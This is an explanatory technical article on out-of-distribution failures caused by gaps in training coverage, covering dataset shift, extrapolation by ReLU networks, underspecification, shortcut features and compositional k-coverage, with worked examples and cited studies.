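# Out-of-distribution failures caused by incomplete training coverage

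## What training coverage is and what it means to fail outside it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the right output, such as the word "bicycle". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those in the examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) failure is an error on an input or task that was missing from those examples or too rare in them for the model to learn. A model can fail in this way even after passing every test its developers gave it, because developers usually take the test examples from the same pool as the training examples.

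A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. The training distribution describes the examples a model learned from, and the deployment distribution describes what people feed into it once it is in use. Madan (2024) notes in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* that a collection of personal emails is much more likely to contain a wedding invitation than a collection of workplace emails, though both consist of ordinary English. In the standard set-up, the training data and the ordinary test data come from one distribution, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from another. Madan concedes that nobody can write down the distribution of, say, all possible pictures of dogs, so researchers usually have to estimate its boundary.

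Training relies on the training data and the deployment data having similar distributions. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, explain why for medical prediction. A developer wants a low average error over all future patients. Nobody can compute that error, so training minimises the average error over the patients in the dataset instead. This works only if the future patients come from the same population. Their example is a million-dollar contest in 2017 to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The people in the data were smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia, so in an ordinary hospital the winning model could mistake signs of another disease for cancer.

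### Support and the kinds of dataset shift

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have a non-zero chance of occurring under it. Any one exact photograph has a probability of practically zero, so Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, count an input as part of the support if every region around it, however small, has positive probability. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish four cases: the training and deployment supports match, the training support is wider, the deployment support is wider, or the two overlap only in part. The first two cases leave no gap. In the other two, the deployed model receives inputs for which it has no training examples. Fang and colleagues consider these two cases more common now, because of biases in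 data collection.

Training coverage is the set of inputs, combinations of parts or tasks for which the training data give a model evidence of the right behaviour. It is somewhat narrower than support, which includes any input with a positive probability in training, even one that appears only twice in a million examples, or never. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about rare combinations, which are technically in-distribution but have so little evidence behind them that in practice they lie outside coverage. Coverage therefore comes in degrees, whereas support is a yes-or-no idealisation that simplifies the mathematics. A training gap is anything the deployed system will need that its training did not cover.

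Dataset shift is any difference between the training and deployment distributions. Researchers usually divide it into three kinds, according to which part of the distribution changes. Below, p(y|x) is the probability of each output given the input.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example | Is it a coverage problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs, p(x) | The right output for a given input, p(y\|x) | A vision model that learned from daytime images works at night | Yes, if some deployment inputs fall outside the training support or are very rare in it |
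| Label shift, or prior-probability shift | How often each output occurs, p(y) | What the inputs of each class look like, p(x\|y) | A disease becomes more common but looks the same in each patient | Only if a class was missing or nearly missing from training |
| Concept shift | The right output for a given input, p(y\|x) | How often each input occurs, p(x) | A company widens its definition of spam, so the same emails need a new label | No: the inputs are familiar and the learned answer is out of date |

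So none of the three terms refers specifically to a coverage failure. If a clinic's patients are older on average than those in the training data, that is a covariate shift, but coverage is intact as long as the data include enough old people. Dockès and colleagues simulated roughly this situation, and a flexible model did well on the older population without any correction. A label shift is even easier to handle when the new label frequencies are known, because the developer can adjust the predicted probabilities with Bayes' rule without changing the model. Both approaches work because the training data include every kind of patient.

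Authors also use different terms for the same coverage problem. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the arrival of an entirely new class as an example of label shift, while the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) classifies it as "concept/semantic shift".

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes a distinction that fits coverage more closely. It separates diversity shift, which comes from features that occur in only one of the two datasets, from correlation shift, which comes from features that occur in both but whose association with the right answer changes. Its example of correlation shift is a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where colour goes with the label in training and the association flips in the test. The model has seen the colours and the digits, but it fails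 because it relied on colour. Diversity shift is the coverage problem in the strict sense, and it was hard to overcome. On four image datasets dominated by it, Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with fifteen methods designed for OOD data, and only one of the fifteen had a higher average accuracy (71.1% against 70.5%).

Chen and Xia show that concept shift, a change in the right answer for a given input, has no definite value for inputs that never occurred in training. The training distribution determines p(y|x) only where training inputs occur. Elsewhere, any p(y|x) is consistent with it, so a measure of change averaged over those inputs could take any value. Their own measure instead compares each deployment input with nearby training inputs. This gives a usable number, but it depends on what counts as near.

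### Three levels of coverage

A gap in coverage can concern a single input. Suppose a phone app that names garden plants was trained only on photographs of European species. Those photographs contain no evidence about an Australian banksia, and using them more carefully would not supply any.

Training data can also lack a combination of familiar parts. Madan describes a network trained on images of a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, which then has to recognise a Thunderbird from the side. Thunderbirds and side views each have positive probability in training, but their combination has zero probability, so checking car models and viewpoints separately would not reveal the gap. Chang and colleagues define a stricter measure for such cases, k-coverage, which counts the inputs reachable from training examples by swapping parts that behaved identically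 in at least k shared contexts.

Finally, training may leave out a whole task. Suppose a shop trains an assistant to answer customers' questions about refunds, and later connects it to the payment system and has it issue the refunds. Customers write the same messages as before, so a check on the inputs would flag nothing unusual, but the assistant wasn't trained to look up an order, decide on an amount, or make the payment exactly once.

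*Beyond I.I.D* (2020), a paper on answering questions from structured databases, separates three levels of generalisation: questions like those in training, questions that combine known elements in an unseen logical form, and questions with at least one element absent from training. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers on language models and lists generalisation to new combinations, new tasks and new domains as different types. These distinctions matter because evidence at one level does not carry over to the next. Training can include all the parts of a question but not their combination, or all the inputs for a task but not the task itself.

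### The operating domain

Whether a gap counts against a system depends on what the system is for. A system's operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which its developers intend it to work. In driving, this is called the operational design domain (ODD), and standards build on it. Hodge and colleagues explain that safety claims about an autonomous system are conditional on this domain, so nobody can assume the guarantees still hold once the system leaves it.

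Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to show how the operational design domain (ODD) can differ from what the training data covers. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD but poorly covered. A model can also fail to learn a particular sign because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score. They attribute this last failure to how the model learned, not to a shortage of data.

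The failures on the second and third signs are easy to confuse in practice because they look the same to the driver. More images would be the natural remedy for the rare sign but might not help with the other. Telling the two failures apart requires examining the training data, so an explanation that blames "missing data" without doing so is a guess.

Developers can't always disregard situations outside a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for. Hodge and colleagues point out that people sometimes use systems outside their domain on purpose, such as when an owner imports a car designed for American roads into the United Kingdom. For a car designed to drive itself everywhere, the ODD is the whole real world, so every gap in its training falls within that domain.

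### Why an ordinary test misses the gap

The usual way to test a model is to split the available examples at random, train on one part and measure the error on the other. Suppose that, once the model is in use, a share a of its inputs lies outside coverage. Then

total error = (1 − a) × error inside coverage + a × error outside coverage.

Suppose a model errs on 1% of covered inputs and 40% of the others (illustrative figures). If 2% of deployment inputs lie outside coverage, its overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% = 1.78%. If 20% do, it is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 40% = 8.8%. A test set from the training distribution contains no inputs outside coverage, so the measured error rate is 1% in both cases. A larger test set from the same source would only make that estimate more precise.

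Even in the milder case, one input in fifty accounts for about 45% of all errors, and these errors are concentrated on whatever kind of input or group of people the data left out. The formula also assumes that the covered inputs occur in the same proportions as before. If they do not, the first term changes too.

Results in language processing are consistent with this arithmetic. Hupkes and colleagues report that scores on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 in less than a year, while other studies kept finding failures in models with top scores on random splits. Testing on a separately collected dataset helps, but that dataset can have the same gaps as the first. Dockès and colleagues note that if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will probably be scarce in every dataset.

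A tempting way out is to reweight the data one has. In importance weighting, each training example counts in proportion to

w(x, y) = p_deployment(x, y) / p_training(x, y),

so that an example twice as common in deployment as in training counts double. This works well when a group is merely under-represented. Where the training probability is zero, the formula divides by zero, and more to the point there is no example to which anyone could attach a weight. Dockès and colleagues give the plain case of a heart-failure dataset with only men in it. If the dataset held a few women, the analyst could weight them up; with none, no choice of weights makes the data resemble the general population.

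Fang and colleagues prove that when deployment inputs extend beyond the training support, the reweighted error is always lower than the true one, because it leaves out the second term of the sum entirely. With the figures above it would be 0.98% when the gap is 2% and 0.80% when the gap is 20%. The estimate gets better as the model gets worse. (Rescaling the weights so that they average to one would only bring it back to 1%.)

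In a small experiment by Fang and colleagues, the inputs are points in four squares, two on the left and two on the right. All 200 training points come from the left squares, where the top is red and the bottom is blue. In one version the right side follows the same pattern, and a reweighted model does very well. In the other version the right side is reversed, and by their analysis accuracy over all four squares is 50%, no better than guessing. The left squares are identical in both versions, so a learner cannot determine from the training data which pattern the right side follows. The method that Fang and colleagues propose handles both versions by using new data, namely a few labelled points from the right squares.

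Reweighting is also unreliable when very few training examples fall in the deployment region, because those examples get enormous weights and the estimate depends on only a handful of cases. In a synthetic experiment in *Mandoline* (2021), reweighting with such slight overlap gave a worse estimate than no correction at all.

### Failures with other causes

An overfitted model has learned rules that fit its training examples too closely, so it does badly on new examples from the same population. A random split detects this because the model scores poorly on the held-out data, and more data of the same kind usually helps. A coverage failure doesn't lower the held-out score, and more data from the same source doesn't fill the gap. Dockès and colleagues also warn against trying to fix a coverage failure by switching to a simpler model, a common cure for overfitting. In their examples, simpler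 models often coped worse with a shift.

A model that had good coverage when its developers finished it may lose accuracy later because the world changes, for instance when hospitals introduce new diagnostic codes. Some changes make old answers wrong, which is called concept shift. Others introduce inputs that did not exist before, which leaves a training gap that nobody could have filled at the time. Judging whether the developers left something out therefore requires knowing whether those inputs existed when they trained the model.

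The share a in the formula describes ordinary use, where unfamiliar inputs arrive at some natural rate. Attackers choose their inputs, so an attacker who finds one region that the training missed can send only inputs from that region, and a is then 1 for that attacker's inputs. Attackers can also look for inputs very close to the training examples that still make a model fail, so good coverage does not guarantee protection against them.

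## What a model does where it has no data

A trained model returns an output for every input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. The training data alone cannot determine the outputs for these unfamiliar inputs, because many functions fit the same examples but differ elsewhere. The outputs also depend on the model's architecture (the kind of function it can represent), how developers encode the inputs, and the training procedure, including the random numbers used to start it.

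D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, simulated an epidemic in which the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious were unknown. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. If it is 0.2 per day, the counts fit both β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days, but about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second (illustrative figures). In the paper's simulation, forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the value of D at which fitting began determined the forecast. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside information, such as measurements of how long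 patients carry the virus.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of a single unit is flat up to some point and then rises or falls in a straight line, so the graph of a network that adds up many units is a curve made of straight pieces.

Take the curve y = x² and suppose the training data cover only x between −3 and 3. Writing r(u) for max(0, u), six units are enough for a decent fit:

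f(x) = r(x) + r(−x) + 2r(x − 1) + 2r(−x − 1) + 2r(x − 2) + 2r(−x − 2).

This function equals x² at every whole number from −3 to 3 and is never more than 0.25 off in between. Its last bend is at x = 2, and beyond that it follows the straight line 5x − 6, regardless of the true curve's shape.

| x | True value, x² | Network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (inside) | 6.25 | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
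| 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 | 56 |

Doubling the number of units, so that the bends are 0.5 apart, cuts the largest error inside the interval to a quarter, but the error at x = 10 only falls from 56 to 52.5. Adding data also mostly helps inside the interval. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes networks of fixed size fitted to the same curve on the same interval. With more training points, the error inside fell by almost a factor of ten, mainly because the existing bends were better placed, but the outermost piece still continued without limit.

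Any ReLU network has finitely many bends, so its predictions must eventually follow a straight line in every direction. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that in practice this happens almost immediately outside the training range, which leaves hardly any room for a good fit to a curved function beyond the data. They trained networks on various curved functions, followed the predictions outwards from the origin, and fitted straight lines to them. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case.

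One theorem covers networks with two layers. Along any direction v, the slope of the prediction between tv and (t + h)v approaches a constant as t grows, and the difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but experiments with ordinary networks of various widths and depths showed the same pattern.

A ReLU network will usually get quadratics, cosines and square roots wrong outside its training data. It can get a linear function right, but only if the training inputs surround the origin in all directions. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant in training, or allowed only negative values for some inputs, the error outside the training data rose sharply even though the target was linear. They connect this to a familiar problem with photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. Such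 data lack some combinations of features, so they don't meet the condition for correct extrapolation.

Networks with other kinds of unit extrapolate differently. Networks of tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, extrapolated a tanh curve well if the training range was wide enough, but extrapolated other functions poorly. A two-layer network of units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic, but a four-layer one did not, because the additional layers produced higher powers of x.

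### The same data in different coordinates

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, show that a network's error outside its training range can depend heavily on how the input is encoded. They trained a network of tanh units on the sine curve between −π and π and tested it on the next full period. Its error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside. They then trained an identical network on the pair (sin x, cos x) instead of x, and its error was 0.3% both inside and outside the range.

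The second encoding works because it wraps the number line around a circle, so every point of the next period lands on a point that training already covered. In that sense, the network did not extrapolate. Whether an input lies outside the training support therefore depends on the coordinates used to represent it. However, the developers had to know that the function was periodic. A ninth-degree polynomial also matches the sine to within about 1% on the training range, but diverges from it beyond that range.

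Ordinary testing may not show which assumption is right. Aguilar and colleagues consider two candidate processes that typically differ by ε on the training range, and n examples with noise of size σ. They prove that no test using only those examples can be right with probability above Φ(√n·ε / 2σ) for both candidates, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the limit is about 52%, barely better than chance. With 10,000 examples, it is 69%.

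The theorem does not apply when noise is low, as in the sine experiment. Even so, cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data as a test, picked the periodic encoding in only 81.3% of 300 trials. Testing the candidates on points just beyond the training range identified it every time. This test requires a few examples from outside that range, so it works by slightly extending coverage.

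Xu and colleagues had already proposed that built-in structure helps extrapolation, to explain why networks designed for graphs handle larger graphs than those in training. The 2026 results extend this idea to pretrained models and real data. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of numbers, had an error of 226.2% on the sine task with the raw input and 0.1% with sine and cosine columns, with no change to its weights. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. Its AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.998 on images from those hospitals and 0.754 on images from another. Converting every image to a common stain colouring raised the AUC for the new hospital to 0.984 without using any of its images in training. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from differences in colour rather than tissue.

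Well-chosen input coordinates don't guarantee accurate predictions outside the training range. For planets farther from their stars than any in training, a linear regression on the logarithms of distance and stellar mass predicted the orbital period to within 3.8%, as Kepler's third law would suggest. A neural network given the same logarithms was off by 60.9%. In a task with four linked periodic inputs, encoding only some of them correctly led to larger errors outside the training range than encoding none.

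### Learned models of physical systems

The same difficulty arises when researchers train a model to reproduce how a physical system moves over time. For example, a ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys settles in one or the other depending on where it starts, and recordings from the left valley contain no information about the shape of the right one. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that if a model class is flexible enough and has no built-in physical knowledge, infinitely many models in that class reproduce the observed region perfectly but still have at least some fixed amount of error elsewhere.

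Göring and colleagues tested three common kinds of model on a system with two resting states, training each kind 50 times on data from one side. The models failed on the other side, and more data from the first side did not help. The same architectures learned the whole system when the data came from both sides, so they could represent it. The researchers also took models that already handled both sides and trained them further on only one. The error on the omitted side rose about twentyfold, while the error on the side they trained on barely changed. Training on partial data can thus move a model away from a correct solution it already has.

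A method that builds equations from a list of candidate terms did generalise from one side to the other when the list included the right terms, but it too failed when the list lacked the cubic term in the true equation.

*Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of predicting what happens past a tipping point, where a small change in some condition gives a system a different long-term behaviour. Earlier models described each set of conditions with a single learned number, which controlled both where the system comes to rest and how it moves nearby. In real systems these often change independently, so Trede and colleagues gave each its own number. They trained the new models on a chemical system that can oscillate, using only conditions where it settled down. The models correctly predicted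 that the system would start oscillating under other conditions and stop again as the conditions changed further.

This result weakens any claim that learned models cannot predict an unseen regime, but it requires the changing condition to enter the equations in a simple form. A second technique in the paper assumes that the condition affects only a few terms in those equations. For models that advance in discrete time steps, Trede and colleagues could not remove the remaining mismatch, so they derived a limit on how far to trust the prediction.

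Developers may have no way of knowing in advance whether a model will extrapolate. *Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks* (2026) reports on networks that had to predict the onset of chaos beyond their training range. Refitting the last layer recovered the transition to chaos for a minority of the network designs, and no check inside the training range identified those designs in advance.

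### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with about the same score on ordinary held-out data. They tested for this by training the same model repeatedly, changing only a small detail, usually the random seed, which fixes the random numbers used in training. They confirmed that the models scored about the same on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in ways that matter in practice.

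In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely helped predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Pairs of copies gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of a separate set that showed familiar objects in varied settings.

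All 50 copies lost roughly 56 points on pixelated images, so the seed explains only the spread of scores around the new average. Because of that spread, choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not reliably give the most robust one. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed produces only some of the models that fit equally well, so the measured spread understates how much such models could differ.

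A larger classifier, pretrained on about 300 million images, averaged 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated photographs, far better than ResNet-50, but its accuracy still varied much more between runs on some kinds of damage than on clean images. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a medical system that detects eye disease. They trained ten versions that were identical except for random starting values in the last stage of training. Performance varied more between versions on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera type, but the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

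### Shortcuts and irrelevant features

Equally accurate models can rely on different cues. A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, reliance on shortcut features. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous. A patient seeking a first diagnosis has no ink marks.

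In that example, the most accurate model for the training data has to use the shortcut, because the doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. In other cases, a model can be just as accurate without the cue. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, varying only the random seeds. The versions performed about equally well on the ordinary test, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The data and architecture therefore didn't determine how much a version relied on gender.

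*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that can occur without a misleading cue. In the paper's mathematical model, each input combines core features, which determine the class, with background features, which are unrelated to it. A ReLU network trained in the usual way still learns both.

ReLU units learn background features because, early in training, each unit comes to respond mainly to one of the two classes. An example does not update a unit that outputs zero for it, so each unit learns almost entirely from the class it responds to. Training adds the background features in that class's examples to the unit's weights. Examples of the other class contain the same background and would have cancelled the addition, but the unit is inactive for them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the background does cancel out in a purely linear network, where every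 unit responds to both classes.

A change in background can stop a unit from responding to the core feature. Suppose the unit outputs max(0, c + b), where the core feature contributes c = 1 and the background contributes b. During training, b stays between 0 and 1, so the unit is always active for its class. If b = −1 in a new setting, the unit outputs zero and the core feature contributes nothing, although it is as clear as before. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their model the training error approaches zero while the error under such a shift remains large.

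The two accounts differ in what is wrong with the training data. With a shortcut, the cue and the answer occur together too often, so examples that break the association should help. Feature contamination involves no such association. Every background already appears equally often with both classes in the theoretical model, so balancing them would change nothing. The data lack the range of backgrounds that occur in use, which is a gap in coverage in the strict sense.

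Zhang and colleagues tested whether missing knowledge explains failures on real images by training new networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP and similar pretrained models, which perform well when the setting changes. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data. On five sets of shifted photographs, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between standard models and the originals. Shortcuts are a poor explanation for the remaining half, since a copy should have the same shortcuts as the original. Feature contamination fits the result, and the researchers saw the same one-sided unit responses in deep networks. However, their proofs cover only two-layer networks with two classes. They conjecture that varied pretraining helps by making irrelevant features easier to separate from useful ones rather than by removing them.

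### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues gave the classic limit on how much worse a model can do in a new domain in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For a classifier h from some class of models, trained on a source distribution S and used on a target distribution T,

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The first term on the right is the model's error on the source, which an ordinary test measures. The distance d(S, T) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the class could achieve on the two domains. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both. Measuring λ requires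 labels for target inputs.

The bound becomes uninformative when the source and target supports do not overlap and the models are flexible. Some pair of models will then give the same output on every source input and different outputs on every target input. This makes d equal to 2, its maximum, so the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%.

The four-square experiment by Fang and colleagues is a case of partial overlap, because training covered only the two left squares and deployment covered all four. Two flexible models can agree on the left and disagree everywhere on the right, which is half of the deployment inputs, so ½d is 50%. Some flexible model gets all four squares right, so λ is zero. For a model with no training error, the bound is therefore 50% in both versions of the experiment. This equals the model's error when the right side reverses the pattern, but is far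 above its error when the right side repeats the pattern.

Restricting the class of models can shrink the distance d. If every model in the class ignores whether a point is on the left or the right, any two of them disagree equally often in training and deployment, so d is zero. When the pattern repeats, λ is also zero and the bound correctly gives an error of zero, but when the pattern reverses, λ rises to 50%. The restriction has moved the uncertainty from d, which developers can estimate from unlabelled inputs, to λ, which they cannot.

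### Why the errors are often confident

A classifier usually converts its internal scores into probabilities, and people read the highest probability as its confidence. Training pushes the probability of the right answer towards 100% and normally includes no examples where the model should be uncertain. Outside the data, a ReLU network's score can keep rising in a straight line, which raises its confidence. With two classes, a score s gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the score rises from 2 at the edge of the data to 7 farther out, confidence rises from 88% to 99.9%, although the model has less evidence there.

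Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks almost always become highly confident far enough from their training data. How much this matters in practice depends on how far inputs can get from that data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence cannot grow without limit when inputs are bounded, as pixel brightness is.

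In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) examined eight datasets and found that predictions on complex inputs often drift towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. That constant tends to be close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. With ten equally common classes, this would be a cautious 10% for each. But if 95% of the training images show healthy tissue, the best guess is "healthy" with 95% confidence, and a model that falls back on it will be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar tumour.

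Checking a model's confidence scores on covered inputs also does not show how reliable those scores will be elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues compared how closely the probabilities given by two of their eye-disease models matched the actual frequency of disease. The two models were nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data. On a fifth type, absent from the training data, the relation between predicted and actual risk differed markedly between the two models.

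## Familiar parts in unseen combinations

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. If an instruction has n slots and each slot can take m values, there are m^n possible instructions, but m examples are enough to show every value once. For example, if each of a robot's tasks combines one of four objects, one of four containers and one of four buttons, there are 64 possible tasks. Four tasks can cover every value, but covering every pair of values takes at least 16. With ten slots of ten values each, there are ten billion possible instructions, and ten examples can still cover every value. Nobody can collect all ten billion, so it matters which combinations a model can work out from the others.

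Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced an early test of this problem, SCAN, in 2018. A network had to translate simple commands into actions. It might learn "jump", "walk" and "walk twice", then be tested on "jump twice". Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* that models in this line of work typically did well on random splits of the data but failed on new combinations of familiar parts.

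### Swapping parts that behave alike

The k-coverage measure of Chang and colleagues counts the inputs reachable from training examples by swapping functionally equivalent fragments. Two fragments that can fill the same positions in an input share a context when the training data contain both with the rest of the input unchanged. They are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts and the outputs agree in all of them.

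The substitution graph has one point for every possible input, including those absent from training, and a line joins two points if their inputs differ only by a swap of k-equivalent fragments. The k-coverage of a dataset is the set of all inputs connected, directly or through other inputs, to at least one training example.

For example, suppose an input has three symbols. A first step turns the first two into a hidden state, and a second step combines that state with the third symbol to give the output. The learner sees only the inputs and outputs of these five examples:

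| Training input | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A B p | s | 7 |
| C D p | s | 7 |
| A B q | s | 4 |
| G H p | t | 3 |
| E F r | s | 2 |

The input C D q is not among them, but it is covered. AB and CD both give 7 before p, so they are equivalent at k = 1. Replacing CD with AB turns C D q into A B q, whose output, 4, is also the right answer for C D q. GH also occurs before p but gives 3, so it is not interchangeable with either.

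The right answer for E F q is also 4, because EF leads to the same hidden state. But EF occurs only before r, and AB and CD never do, so the data contain no evidence that EF behaves like them, and E F q is outside coverage. A conventional test would still count it as in-distribution, because both steps it needs occur in the training examples. EF leads to s in the last example, and s with q gives 4 in the third. Adding the example A B r, with output 2, would bring E F q into coverage.

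A higher k reduces the chance that two fragments agree only by coincidence. If the outputs are chosen at random from 50 symbols, two fragments with different hidden states agree in a given context one time in 50, and in two given contexts one time in 2,500. Requiring k = 2 would remove C D q from coverage here, because AB and CD share only one context.

### How accuracy depends on k

Chang and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2, a small language-model design from 2019, from scratch on two-step tasks like this one. They used 50 symbols and filled in the table for each step at random, so a model had no other pattern to exploit. They marked 70% of each step's possible inputs as seen and drew training examples only from combinations in which both steps were seen. About 61,000 of the 125,000 possible inputs meet that condition.

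With 10,000 training examples, accuracy on unseen combinations rose with k, the number of shared contexts. The model learned combinations with many shared contexts quickly, but those with few improved only late in training, even with 50,000 passes through the data. Just 5,000 examples were enough to cover all these test inputs at k = 1, so one shared context was too little evidence in practice. On inputs that needed at least one step absent from training, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long the model trained. No learner could do better on those inputs because the tables were random, so this result mainly confirms that the design left no other way to find the answer.

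The theorem in the paper concerns how much data a learner confined to k-coverage needs to get every unseen combination of seen steps right. For a two-step task with n symbols, the number of examples must grow roughly as n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

A rough calculation gives the same exponent. There are n² possible first pairs and about n hidden states, so about n pairs lead to each state. If training contains N of the n³ inputs, each input is included with probability p = N/n³. Two pairs then share about np² contexts on average, and the chance that they share at least k is roughly (np²)^k. For the n pairs that lead to the same state to form one group, each needs about one link to another, so n(np²)^k must be around 1. Solving for N gives the formula, leaving out logarithmic factors.

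The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k grows. At 2.25, going from 50 symbols to 200 takes about 23 times as much data, while the number of possible inputs grows 64-fold. Chang and colleagues measured these exponents:

| Model size (parameters) | Two steps | Two parallel steps, then a joining step | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
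| 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

The largest model has over 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet all three two-step values fall in the predicted range and the three-step values barely change. The exponent is less clearly stable for the parallel task, where it falls as the model grows. Overall, increasing model size did not remove the need for more combinations.

### When one part affects the answer twice

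Swapping stops working if part of the input affects the output by two routes, which Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity. Suppose the second symbol also feeds directly into the second step. AB and CD may still lead to the same hidden state, but B and D also affect the output directly, so only pairs with the same second symbol are interchangeable. The evidence for each hidden state is then split into up to 50 groups, one for each second symbol.

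On the ordinary two-step task, GPT-2 went from failure to complete success at around 20,000 examples. On the ambiguous task, it still failed with 50,000 examples, most of the available combinations. Neither the 1.5-billion-parameter model nor Mamba, a different architecture, did noticeably better. After 36,000 passes through the data, GPT-2 reached 96%, but it had learned a separate version of each hidden state for each second symbol.

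Chain-of-thought training, in which the model learns to write out the hidden state before the answer, reduces the data needed. The exponent for three steps fell from about 2.6 to 1.76. Tasks with two, three and five steps had nearly the same exponent, because writing out each state turns a long chain into a series of single steps. The training improved accuracy but did not remove path ambiguity, and accuracy stayed short of perfect under conditions that were sufficient for the ordinary task.

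Real tasks usually have regularities that Chang and colleagues deliberately removed. A model might correctly handle inputs outside k-coverage by learning that the order of two numbers doesn't matter in addition, or by reusing one operation at several points in a chain.

### Pairs of values in robot tasks

Wang and colleagues looked for a compromise between showing each value once and showing every combination. In their main simulated task, a robot arm places one of four objects in one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons. They selected 16 of the 64 possible combinations so that every pair of values (object and container, object and button, container and button) occurs exactly once. One way to build such a set is to number the values from 0 to 3 and choose the button by adding the object and container numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 4.

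The robot trained on these 16 tasks succeeded in 78.2% of attempts on the other 48. A second robot, trained and tested on all 64 tasks, succeeded in 78.6%. Both robots received the same total number of demonstrations, so the second had a quarter as many per task. With that total fixed, concentrating on 16 well-chosen tasks worked about as well as spreading the demonstrations over all 64. When the total was smaller, the 16-task set did better, and the difference shrank as the number of demonstrations grew.

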